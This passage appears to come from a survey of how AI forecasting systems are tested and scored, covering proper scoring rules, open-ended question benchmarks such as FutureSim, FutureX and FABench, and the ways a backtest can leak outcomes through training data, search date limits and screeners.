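Higher is better, unlike with the usual Brier score. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0%, which amounts to abstaining, always scores 0.

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 85% | 0.98 | −0.72 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the answer really has a probability *p* of being right. The expected score is

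*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score, *p*², by stating the true probability. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the forecaster should also name the answer that seems most likely.

Under this formula, a forecaster can easily do worse than abstaining, because the expected score falls below zero once *q* is more than twice *p*. On hard questions, where the best available answer may have only a 20% chance of being right, a forecaster who gives it 45% is expected to lose points.

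One training example shows a model learning to reduce its penalty for wrong answers by lowering its confidence. The question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model said South Korea with a probability of 85% and scored −0.72. Partway through, it gave the same answer at 60% and scored −0.36. Later it said China and scored −0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 30%.

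When used as a training reward, this score gives a model little reason to look for a good guess if even the best one is unlikely to be right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.05², or 0.0025, on average. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, in about 40% of samples. They then added one point for every correct answer, and the share of "Unknown" fell to about 4%. With the added point, the expected reward is *p* + 2*pq* − *q*², which is still greatest when *q* equals *p*, but a 5% guess now earns about 0.05 on average. Rewarding correct answers alone, with no penalty for false confidence, made the model so overconfident that its average score was below zero.

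### Scoring several answers

When a forecaster can give only one answer and thinks two candidates have chances of 50% and 30%, the second does not affect the score. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave forecasts with several answers to later work.

*FutureSim*, from an overlapping team in May 2026, lets forecasters list up to five answers, each with its own probability. The probabilities can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder stands for everything the forecaster hasn't named. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps, including the gap for the true answer if it isn't on the list. Suppose a forecaster gives A 50% and B 30%:

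| True answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − (0.5 − 1)² − 0.3² | 0.66 |
| B | 1 − 0.5² − (0.3 − 1)² | 0.26 |
| Neither | 1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 1² | −0.34 |

If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.2 × (−0.34), or 0.34. Naming A alone would have an expected score of 0.25, so the second answer adds 0.09, which is 0.3². In general, an extra answer with a true probability *b* adds *b*² if the forecaster reports that probability honestly. A second candidate at 30% is therefore well worth listing, but a fifth at 2% would add only 0.0004.

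With one answer, the formula gives the same results as before. It is also proper, because any departure from the forecaster's true beliefs lowers the expected score by the sum of the squared differences.

A forecast can include the right answer and still score poorly. *FutureSim* gives the example of a 2026 Super Bowl forecast that assigns 55% to the Kansas City Chiefs, 20% to the Buffalo Bills, 15% to the Seattle Seahawks and 10% to the San Francisco 49ers. The Seahawks won, and the forecast scores −0.075, slightly worse than making no forecast.

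The proof that the score is proper assumes that all the listed answers are different. Balendra Shah, who became prime minister of Nepal in March 2026, is better known as Balen Shah. A forecaster who listed each name at 40% would score 0.28 (1 − 0.6² − 0.6²) if the marker accepted both, while a single entry at 80% would score 0.96. To prevent this, a language model first groups answers that mean the same thing. Marking therefore depends on two judgements by language models, and an error in either changes the score.

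### How well OpenForecaster did

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster by training Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The model received five passages for each question, taken from news published at least a month before the resolution date. It answered 33% of the 302 test questions correctly. With a test set this size, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

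It had a better average score than gpt-oss-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than the other large models in the comparison. Its advantage was therefore mostly in how well its confidence matched how often it was right. Training on the same questions raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

An accuracy of 33% has no obvious baseline, because the chance of guessing a free-text answer depends on how many answers are plausible. Some questions in the team's practice set are effectively multiple choice. One asks which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm will affect, and there are only five others. Another asks which of three named golfers will have the lowest first-round score. In the practice set, the trained model correctly answered 51% of questions beginning with "which", 34%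 of those beginning with "who", and 29% of those beginning with "what". The same model would score higher on a test set with more "which" questions.

Removing hints made a large difference to training. The team trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on different versions of the data. The copy trained on 30,000 raw questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. The second copy improved after training on 30,000 questions with the hints removed. The third, trained on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, did best.

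Some remaining hints may still have affected the results. One practice question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitor programme. Before training, the model gave a 95% probability to Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, who had made a similar demand earlier. After training, it gave 70% to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and scored 0.91. The paper presents this as a forecast that training corrected. But the question's background mentioned that the secretary of state issues such orders, and the model's written reasoning relied on that sentence. The model had learned to use the question's text more carefully, which is useful, but it hadn't predicted anything about the dispute with Harvard.

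Training on one question format did little to improve results on the other. In a separate experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions of one kind or on an equal mixture. Training on free text alone raised its average free-text score from −0.009 to 0.086, but didn't improve its results on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes/no questions alone left the free-text score almost unchanged, at 0.004. The mixture raised the free-text score to 0.065 and also improved the yes/no results, so the team trained the final version of OpenForecaster on both formats.

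This may be because the two formats reward different habits. In a free-text question, the model has to find the most likely answer, which often has a probability well below 50%. In a yes/no question, it has to judge one stated possibility, and "nothing will happen" is often the best forecast. Even OpenForecaster, which had trained on some yes/no questions, gave less consistent probabilities for an event happening and not happening. On one measure, this inconsistency was 46% higher after training than before, although most other kinds of inconsistency decreased.

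### Three months of news in FutureSim

*FutureSim* tests whether an agent can keep its forecasts up to date as news arrives. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, which resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Each simulated day adds that day's news to a frozen corpus of about seven million articles. The agent can search the corpus and revise any forecast, then move on to the next day. When a question resolves, the agent receives the answer and its score.

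The questions come from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, about 3% of which led to a question that passed every check. Roughly three quarters of the questions are about international politics, war or sport. The builders used a version of the OpenForesight method with stricter checks on when each answer became predictable. For example, one question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States to decide whether the two had kept their measles-free status. The agency named Mexico in January 2026, but GPT-5.5, searching the web, found that public evidence had already pointed to Mexico in November 2025, so the builders discarded the question.

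GPT-5.5 was also the best forecaster. Its top answer was right on 25% of the questions. The three agents using models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, each got some questions right, but their average scores were negative, so they would have scored higher by not forecasting.

Overconfidence explains much of this. Even for GPT-5.5, 27% of the wrong final forecasts gave the top answer a probability of at least 50%, and each of those lost at least a quarter of a point. GLM 5.1 rarely made that mistake but seldom updated its forecasts. Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on only 37% of the questions and still finished with a score below zero.

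DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by often predicting that nothing would happen, for example "no new appointment". This would be sensible on a forecasting site, but a question written from a news report about an appointment nearly always has a name as its answer. An agent can therefore score higher by noticing how the questions are made and leaving out the possibility of no appointment than by giving it a realistic probability.

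Accuracy is low partly because the builders removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. In the final forecasts, none of the four best models had a correct top answer for 229 of the 330 questions, and all four had one for 33. The 25% can't be compared directly with OpenForecaster's 33%, which came from an easier set of questions and month-old news.

The software around the models also affected the results. Adding memory tools and advice on how to organise the work raised the agents' negative scores above zero. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 answered each question separately, the day before it resolved, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 31%. It had no more news than an agent in the simulation could have found by that day, so it had been missing or forgetting useful evidence during the simulation. Its average score hardly improved because it still distributed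 its probabilities badly.

These results date from May 2026, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better.

### FutureX's open-ended levels

Both of these question sets are backtests. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FutureX*, introduced a live benchmark that includes open-ended questions. It collects questions from 195 websites, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), and releases a new set every week. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels:

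| Level | Type of question | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One correct option from a short list | 10% |
| 2 | Several correct answers, found by wide search | 20% |
| 3 | Open-ended, about things that change little | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about things that change a lot | 40% |

The second level uses F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. Suppose five answers are correct and a forecaster gives four, of which three are right. Precision, the share of the forecaster's answers that are right, is 3/4. Recall, the share of the correct answers that the forecaster found, is 3/5. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Listing every possible answer would give perfect recall but poor precision.

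On the open levels, a language model marks each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong, and an incomplete answer can get some credit. Numerical answers on the fourth level get credit for being close. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the formula as max(0, 1 − (*ŷ* − *y*)²), where *ŷ* is the forecast and *y* the true number. For this to work, the error must first be scaled suitably. Otherwise, a forecast of a share index that missed by a single point would score zero, while any forecast of an interest rate written as a decimal would score close to 1.

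FutureX marks only the answer and not any stated probability, so it measures how often a system is right. The scores in OpenForesight and *FutureSim* also measure how well a system's stated probabilities match its accuracy.

Chai and colleagues compared systems on 61 old FutureX questions, with a filter to hide web pages that revealed the outcome. All scores are out of 100:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
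|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no web access | 66.7 | 21.6 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with web tools | 70.0 | 66.8 | 12.6 | 22.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with web tools | 68.6 | 64.0 | 12.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 |
| Their own team of GPT-5.4 agents | 84.3 | 71.7 | 14.1 | 31.3 | 39.5 |

Every system did far worse on the open levels. GPT-5.4 without web access got two thirds of the first-level questions right, probably because a short list lets a model rule out unlikely options from general knowledge. It scored almost nothing on the third level. Web access helped most on the second level, where it tripled the score, and barely changed the score on the first.

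The results for open questions come from only nine questions on the third level and 18 on the fourth. The best third-level score, 14.1, is equivalent to little more than one question out of nine. The weights make the problem worse, because each fourth-level question is worth 2.2 points of the overall score and each first-level question only 0.6. The team of agents beat its nearest rival, a majority vote of five GPT-5.4 runs, by 2.7 points overall, a gap that one or two open questions could account for. The evidence that open questions are harder is strong, but this set is too small to rank the systems on them.

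Researchers who use FutureX often leave out the open questions. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 86 of its yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the model's high accuracy there doesn't measure how well it answers FutureX's free-text questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, from November 2026, reports scores for the first two levels. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses FutureX to test a method of combining evidence, but the method handles numbers and listed options and has no free-text version. A high FutureX score may therefore reflect only the easier, closed part of the benchmark.

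### Longer answers

People want more from a forecast than a name or short phrase. Someone who asks how a government will respond to an earthquake wants to know what it will do, in what order and with what effect. *OpenEP* (2024), by Guan, Peng and colleagues, was an early attempt to test forecasts of this kind, with data in Chinese and English. Its questions cover an event's place, time, development, outcome and impact, and how people respond to it, with a further category for anything else. The recorded answers are free text, which preserves details that a one-word answer would lose. Guan and colleagues also built a system that first identifies who has a stake in an event and uses this to generate further questions. They found that existing language models had difficulty making accurate free-text predictions.

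OpenForecast, a large set of open-ended questions that Wang, Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, includes short-term questions with more than one valid answer. For these questions, a marker has to compare each forecast with a set of valid answers, so that a correct forecast is not marked wrong just because the key gives a different correct answer.

*Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) narrowed both sets before using them. It extracted short spans from OpenEP's long recorded answers to make marking more reliable, which brought OpenEP much closer to a test of short answers. It also left out questions about time and place as too uncertain and unsuited to its task. From OpenForecast it took only the short-term questions.

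Chandak and colleagues left long forecasts out of OpenForesight because it is unclear how to grade them. One difficulty is that a long forecast makes many claims. If a forecast of the response to an earthquake makes five independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A marker that requires every claim to be right will therefore usually fail a good forecaster.

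If the marker instead gives credit for the share of correct claims, forecasters can raise their scores by adding obvious ones. The same forecaster could add five claims that are 99% certain, such as that the president will express sympathy for the victims, and raise the expected share from 70% to about 85%. To prevent this, the marker would have to judge how informative each claim is as well as whether it came true. Vague claims are even harder to mark, because a claim like "tensions will remain high" fits almost any outcome.

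The recorded answer is also incomplete. A news report describes only the part of the government's response that its journalist chose to cover, and a forecast may correctly predict something that the report doesn't mention. A marker who has only the report can't tell such a claim from an invented one. Searching for further evidence would help, but the marker would then have to resolve every claim as a new question.

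Finally, a single probability cannot cover every claim in a long answer. A forecaster may be almost sure that a government will ask for foreign aid but doubt that it will dismiss a minister. To use a proper scoring rule, someone would have to split the forecast into separate claims, give each a probability and write resolution criteria. The result would be a list of yes/no questions, though the forecaster would still have come up with the possibilities.

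## Keeping the outcome hidden from the forecaster

Free-text answers are hard to guess, but a model can still get them right without forecasting if it already knows the outcome. In a backtest, the outcome can leak through training data and searches, and sometimes the mere fact that a question has resolved reveals the answer. Every defence against leakage has a drawback, usually a longer wait or a narrower choice of evidence.

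### Knowledge from after the training cutoff

Developers publish a training cutoff mainly to warn users that a model may be unreliable about later events. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may describe only the main body of training text. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. They may collect these ratings after the published cutoff, and the ratings can contain a little information about later events.

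Paleka and colleagues give the example of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff is October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. They then added a line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023, and it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The meeting was announced only on 8 November, after the official cutoff. This doesn't prove that the model's training data ran past that cutoff, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the date.

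A chatbot's system prompt can also contain news from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The one on Claude's website reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the cutoff.

A model's release date is the only firm limit on what it may already know, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards. Using that date leaves few resolved questions for testing a new model. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a date a few months after the stated training cutoff instead, but cutoffs now fall so close to release dates that the two rules can give nearly the same date.

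### Telling a model to forget

If a model could set aside what it knows on request, researchers could test it on decades of old questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the models' earliest cutoff and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that could do so should have scored about the same on both groups.

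Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%). Elections and wars get so much coverage that a model probably learns their outcomes more thoroughly.

The newer questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked how people had done. Early forecasts on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The paper presents 0.11 as a score with the instruction in place. It elsewhere gives the remaining gaps as 0.064 to 0.097, so 0.11 is probably the score without it.)

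A comparison of two models gives stronger evidence. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that resolved after both cutoffs.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem. With the instruction in place, more than 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though their reasoning appeared to refer to later events slightly less often.

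A second study, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), found much less sign that models were remembering outcomes. It gave models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search. All four Claude models scored slightly worse on questions resolved by the end of 2024 than on those resolved from mid-2025. The comparison is flawed because three of the four have cutoffs after the later period began. But Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, scored 0.211 on the older questions and 0.183 on the newer ones (lower is better), so memory gave it no visible advantage.

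This is probably because many Polymarket questions concern matters that few people wrote about. For the Claude models, heavily traded questions were harder than the rest in the newer group but not in the older one, as one would expect if models mainly remember prominent events. A backtest on elections is therefore at more risk from remembered outcomes than one on minor markets, though neither can be assumed safe.

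### Searching with a date limit

A forecaster needs recent news, and the easiest way to supply it in a backtest is a search engine set to return only older pages. This method was already unreliable two decades ago, when Lewandowski (2004) found in *Date‐restricted queries in web search engines* that date limits didn't work properly in Google, Yahoo or Teoma.

Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and a 2023 article may now have this week's headlines beside it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January–September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

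The order of search results can leak information about later events even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 ranks articles about American politics near the top, including one on how the Electoral College works. Nobody had a special reason to connect that date with the Electoral College until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently features the city's Institute of Virology. Removing individual pages doesn't solve this, because the hint comes from the selection of pages rather than the content of any one page.

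In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often date limits fail. They took 60 prediction-market questions from September 2026 that had since settled and reran searches they had made while the questions were open, both with and without a limit to earlier pages. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged whether the results nearly stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash also made forecasts from the date-limited results.

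| Search service | Outcome revealed, no date limit | Outcome revealed, with date limit | Brier score with date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable limit | – |

On results recorded while the questions were open, the same model scored 0.224. The improvement with Exa and Tavily is much too large to come from forecasting skill. Exa's date limit removed every page with a known date past the cutoff, but Exa had no date for 61% of its results and let those through. The true leak rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the judge also marked 10% of questions as revealed in the results recorded while the questions were open, and most of those were false alarms or cases where the answer was already public.

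### Questions that have to have resolved

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 could use the question in a backtest. A forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the question has resolved can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

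A question's presence in a set can reveal its answer when researchers collect every question that resolved in some period, including those with later deadlines. Halawi and colleagues' set, which covers June 2023 to January 2024, includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set need no forecasting for this reason, as do at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a set of questions that had resolved by August 2024.

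If a forecaster that would normally score 0.20 on such questions recognises them all and scores 0, its average improves by about 0.008 when they make up 3.8% of the set, and by 0.02 when they make up 10%. The second improvement is larger than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on Bosse and colleagues' questions.

The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This usually means waiting until each question's deadline has passed, which leaves fewer questions.

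### Waiting for the event

Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX avoid all these routes. However, scoring has to wait for the events, and every round has new questions (FutureX released 80 for the week of 16 to 22 September 2026), so scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Chai and colleagues entered the same forecasting system in four consecutive weekly rounds and came fourth, second, first and sixth. The ranks alone don't show whether the system forecast poorly in the last week or the questions suited its rivals.

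A live score also mixes skill at finding articles with skill at reasoning from them, because each system usually does its own searching. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that uses prediction-market questions, separates the two by giving models shared source material. According to Tao and colleagues, its team has also checked time-limited search against results recorded earlier, but the published files leave out the page text, so other researchers can't replay the test exactly.

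### Frozen collections

A frozen corpus can be searched repeatedly with no risk that somebody has updated a page. Autocast's dated news articles were an early example, and FutureSim's are a recent one. For *Bench to the Future*, built in 2025, FutureSearch went further and saved tens of thousands of web pages for each of the 299 questions when it wrote the question. For BTF-2, the company saved about 10,100 pages per question, for a total of some 8.7 million different pages.

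Agents reach these pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates a normal web search. The imitation seems good enough, since Liptay and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 when it researched BTF-2 questions in the frozen corpus and 0.141 when it worked from summaries of research on the live web.

A frozen corpus holds only what its builders thought to collect, so an agent with an original idea about where to look may find nothing there. The builders must also save the pages before the events happen, which means planning each new set months ahead. Freezing the corpus also doesn't remove what newer models learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on BTF-2's questions from October 2025.

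According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), RetroSearch runs a live Google search and then drops every page that isn't in the corpus. The remaining pages are old, but they appear in Google's current order, so the "jan 6" problem remains possible, as RetroSearch's developers acknowledge.

### Dated Reddit posts

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Reddit posts have exact timestamps, and public archives keep monthly copies that don't change. For each Polymarket question, the forecast date is the day before the market closed. The database checks every document against that date before returning it, so the agent can't retrieve later documents by changing its search.

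The choice of questions hides the outcome less well. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit users had discussed beforehand, so they had a language model rate how strongly earlier posts supported the answer that turned out to be right. They kept only markets with strong support, then balanced them by outcome and topic, which left 216. An agent can therefore do well on these markets by choosing whichever answer Reddit users favour, but the same strategy would do worse on ordinary markets, where the popular view is sometimes wrong.

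Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, with Qwen3-32B's falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Some of that gain comes from how the questions were chosen, so the result is good evidence that models can use relevant posts when they exist, but weaker evidence that Reddit helps with forecasting in general.

### Screening live web pages

The remaining approach, used in Agentic Time Machine by Chai and colleagues, lets agents search today's web but has a language model remove anything too recent before the agents see it. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester on 17 January 2026, the model removes an interview from two days later and a search result giving the score.

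Screening a page's text catches leaks that checking its date misses. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices has an old address and an old date, but its table runs up to the present. Chai and colleagues ran five models on the same 61 old FutureX questions with and without the screen. Scores were 25 to 37 points out of 100 lower with the screen, so looking up the answers had accounted for about half or more of each model's original score.

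Researchers disagree about whether the screener should be given the right answer. Chai and colleagues provide it, which helps the screener identify a result on an undated page. Wang and colleagues object that the outcome then affects which evidence is kept. They cite a case where Agentic Time Machine removed a genuine prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched what happened.

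Suppose ten previews of an award appear in time for the agent to use, seven predicting a win for film A and three for film B. If A wins and the screener mistakes four of the correct predictions for leaks, the agent sees three previews for each film. If B wins and the screener removes two of the three correct predictions, the agent sees seven for A and one for B. Either way, the agent has worse evidence than a person had at the time and will tend to score worse than it should.

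Chai and colleagues accept that their screen removes some legitimate pages, but they defend it by reporting that scores with the screen had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on the live FutureX leaderboard (1 would be a perfect match). That figure comes from 11 runs of only five systems in a single week. It suggests that the screen keeps systems in roughly the right order, but it can't show that the remaining evidence is balanced.

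Wang and colleagues built FABench with a screener that is given the page and the forecast date but neither the question nor the answer. It checks only whether the text could have been public by that date. If a few searches of its own don't settle the timing, it withholds the whole page, whereas Agentic Time Machine lets such pages through. The stricter rule removes some pages that contain no leak, but the removals don't depend on whether a page's prediction came true. This approach seems the better choice for a benchmark. A checker that is given the answer is still useful for counting leaks afterwards, as in Tao and colleagues' test, because it doesn't remove any pages.

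FABench's screener withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed in the runs that used only web search. To test it, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, once quickly and once with more effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of pages, and the quick review passed only 14 pages that were flagged as leaks in the careful one. The test measures consistency more than accuracy, since a leak that the model can't recognise would pass both reviews.

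### FABench's questions and settings

FABench consists of 287 yes/no questions asked as of 1 July 2026. Language-model agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 come from Polymarket. Many of the questions concern scheduled announcements, and a fixed rule sets their thresholds from earlier figures. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. Whoever applies the rule can't bias the question, even if they know the result.

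The rest of the set is less well protected. Agents searched the open web when writing the questions on sport, culture, geopolitics and weather, and some of the health questions. Wang and colleagues say that the agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some questions.

The question set also appears to have some logical leakage. Deadlines run up to 184 days after 1 July, which is the end of December, yet every question had resolved by mid-September. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and it has already resolved, the answer is normally yes. This may be one reason why 62% of the answers are yes, when "no" is more common in most sets. A model can exploit this only if it has or can infer the current date, and the software that ran the two GPT-6 models gave it to them.

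Each of eight models answered the questions in four settings:

- **No tools:** the model uses only what it learned in training.
- **Archive:** it searches about 20.1 million news pages saved before 1 July and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then. The ranking uses only documents in the archive.
- **Screened web:** it searches the live web through Serper, and the screener checks the pages.
- **Both:** each search draws on the archive and the screened web.

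The table gives results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
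| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Searching helped every model in every setting. The average gain with both sources was 3.4 points, and searching the archive alone produced about four fifths of that. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from 0.209 to 0.173. Models that read more pages generally gained more. Kimi K3 read between six and seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one and gained 2.4.

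In an earlier trial with 232 questions from 1 March, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher without tools (54.1) than with the archive (52.6) or screened search (53.6). Wang and colleagues allowed only 20 searches and page reads per question in that trial, compared with 100 in the main test, so the benefit of searching may depend on how much searching an agent can do.

Memory of the outcomes probably had little effect on the main results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without tools, 55.0, while someone who knew only that 62% of the answers were yes could have scored 51.5. The model also has the latest stated cutoff, June 2026. Its small lead could come from fresher background knowledge or from a few events after the cutoff.

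### FABench and Polymarket prices

Polymarket had a matching contract for 54 of the questions, including the 33 taken from the site. Wang and colleagues compared each model's forecasts with the market price from about a minute before the forecast date. Without tools, every model did worse than the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, and the best three beat it. The screener blocks prediction-market sites, so the models couldn't look up the price.

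With 54 questions, leads of this size could easily be luck. Market prices were also a weak benchmark for many of the questions, since the median contract among the 33 had only about $10,400 of trading over its whole life. Of the other 21 contracts, 19 had slightly different settlement terms from the matching FABench questions. The comparison supports the claim that the leading models were close to these prices, but not that they can beat a heavily traded market.

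### What the near-equal scores show about leakage

The archive provides a way to check the screener. Its pages come from Common Crawl, a web archive that saved them before 1 July, so they can't contain later news. If the screener were letting many outcomes through, agents using the screened web should do much better than agents using the archive.

They did only slightly better, with screened search leading by an average of 0.92 points (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77) on the 233 questions that every model answered in all settings. On the same index, the date-limited searches in Tao and colleagues' test would raise Gemini 3.8 Flash from 52.7 on results recorded in time to 56.0 with Serper, 63.0 with Tavily and 71.7 with Exa. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but leaks that large would have been obvious.

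The results by subject also suggest that leaks don't explain most of screened search's lead over the news archive. Tao and colleagues found that the leaking pages were mostly final scores, earnings reports and lists of product changes. Leaks should therefore have improved screened search's results in sport and finance, but it did slightly worse than the archive in both. Its lead came mainly from health, technology and culture, where the best evidence is often on a company's or regulator's own site and may be missing from a news archive. Technology is the least certain case, because companies also rewrite those pages after a launch. For example, one of the questions on which screened search did better was whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July.

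Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage accounts for at most the small lead. This assumes that perfectly screened search would do at least as well as the archive. If the screener also withholds useful pages that don't reveal the outcome, perfectly screened search might do worse than the archive, and leaks could be offsetting that loss. The test therefore rules out large leaks but doesn't set a strict upper limit on small ones. It also can't detect the effect of what the models learned in training, which is the same in both settings.

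### Recording searches for later

Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym combines live collection with repeatable tests. While a question is open, it queries four commercial search services every two days and saves the results. Once the outcome is known, any model can read the saved results in date order and forecast at each step. Both the pages and their ranking date from when the question was open, which closes the gap in RetroSearch.

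The first batch opened on 14 September 2026, with 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi and about 131,000 saved search results. The searches cost about $130. Before a model reads the results, the system hides pages dated after the step and pages showing the question's market price.

Because the evidence is fixed, Tao and colleagues could change one part of the forecaster at a time. Switching the search service changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while switching between four models with the same service changed the score by up to 0.027. If each team chooses its own search service, a benchmark's rankings may therefore reflect the services as much as the models.

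All four models did worse than the market on this set. The best model scored 0.217 at the last step before the event, compared with 0.176 for the market price. ForecastGym excluded questions whose price was below 10% or above 90%, so neither the models nor the market could gain much from easy cases.

In this design, a language model plans the searches in advance, and the forecaster can't follow up a lead or open a page to read the rest. This matters because Tao and colleagues found that, in the forecasts that fell furthest behind the market, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. All 150 questions also close within two weeks, and 109 of them concern sport or culture.

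Tao and colleagues rank a model only on batches of questions that opened after its release, to rule out memorized outcomes. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, although it came out after the questions had resolved. When given no evidence, it scored 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time, so there was no sign that it had memorized the outcomes.

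## Turning forecasts into scores and rankings

An average Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate *b* of an event and always states it has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. If a benchmark has many rare events, even forecasters with little skill will get low (good) scores.

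### Even-odds questions and rare events

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set of 100 questions, 50 with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. The table compares a forecaster who knows only the base rates with two better forecasters.

| Forecaster | Even-odds questions | Rare events | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
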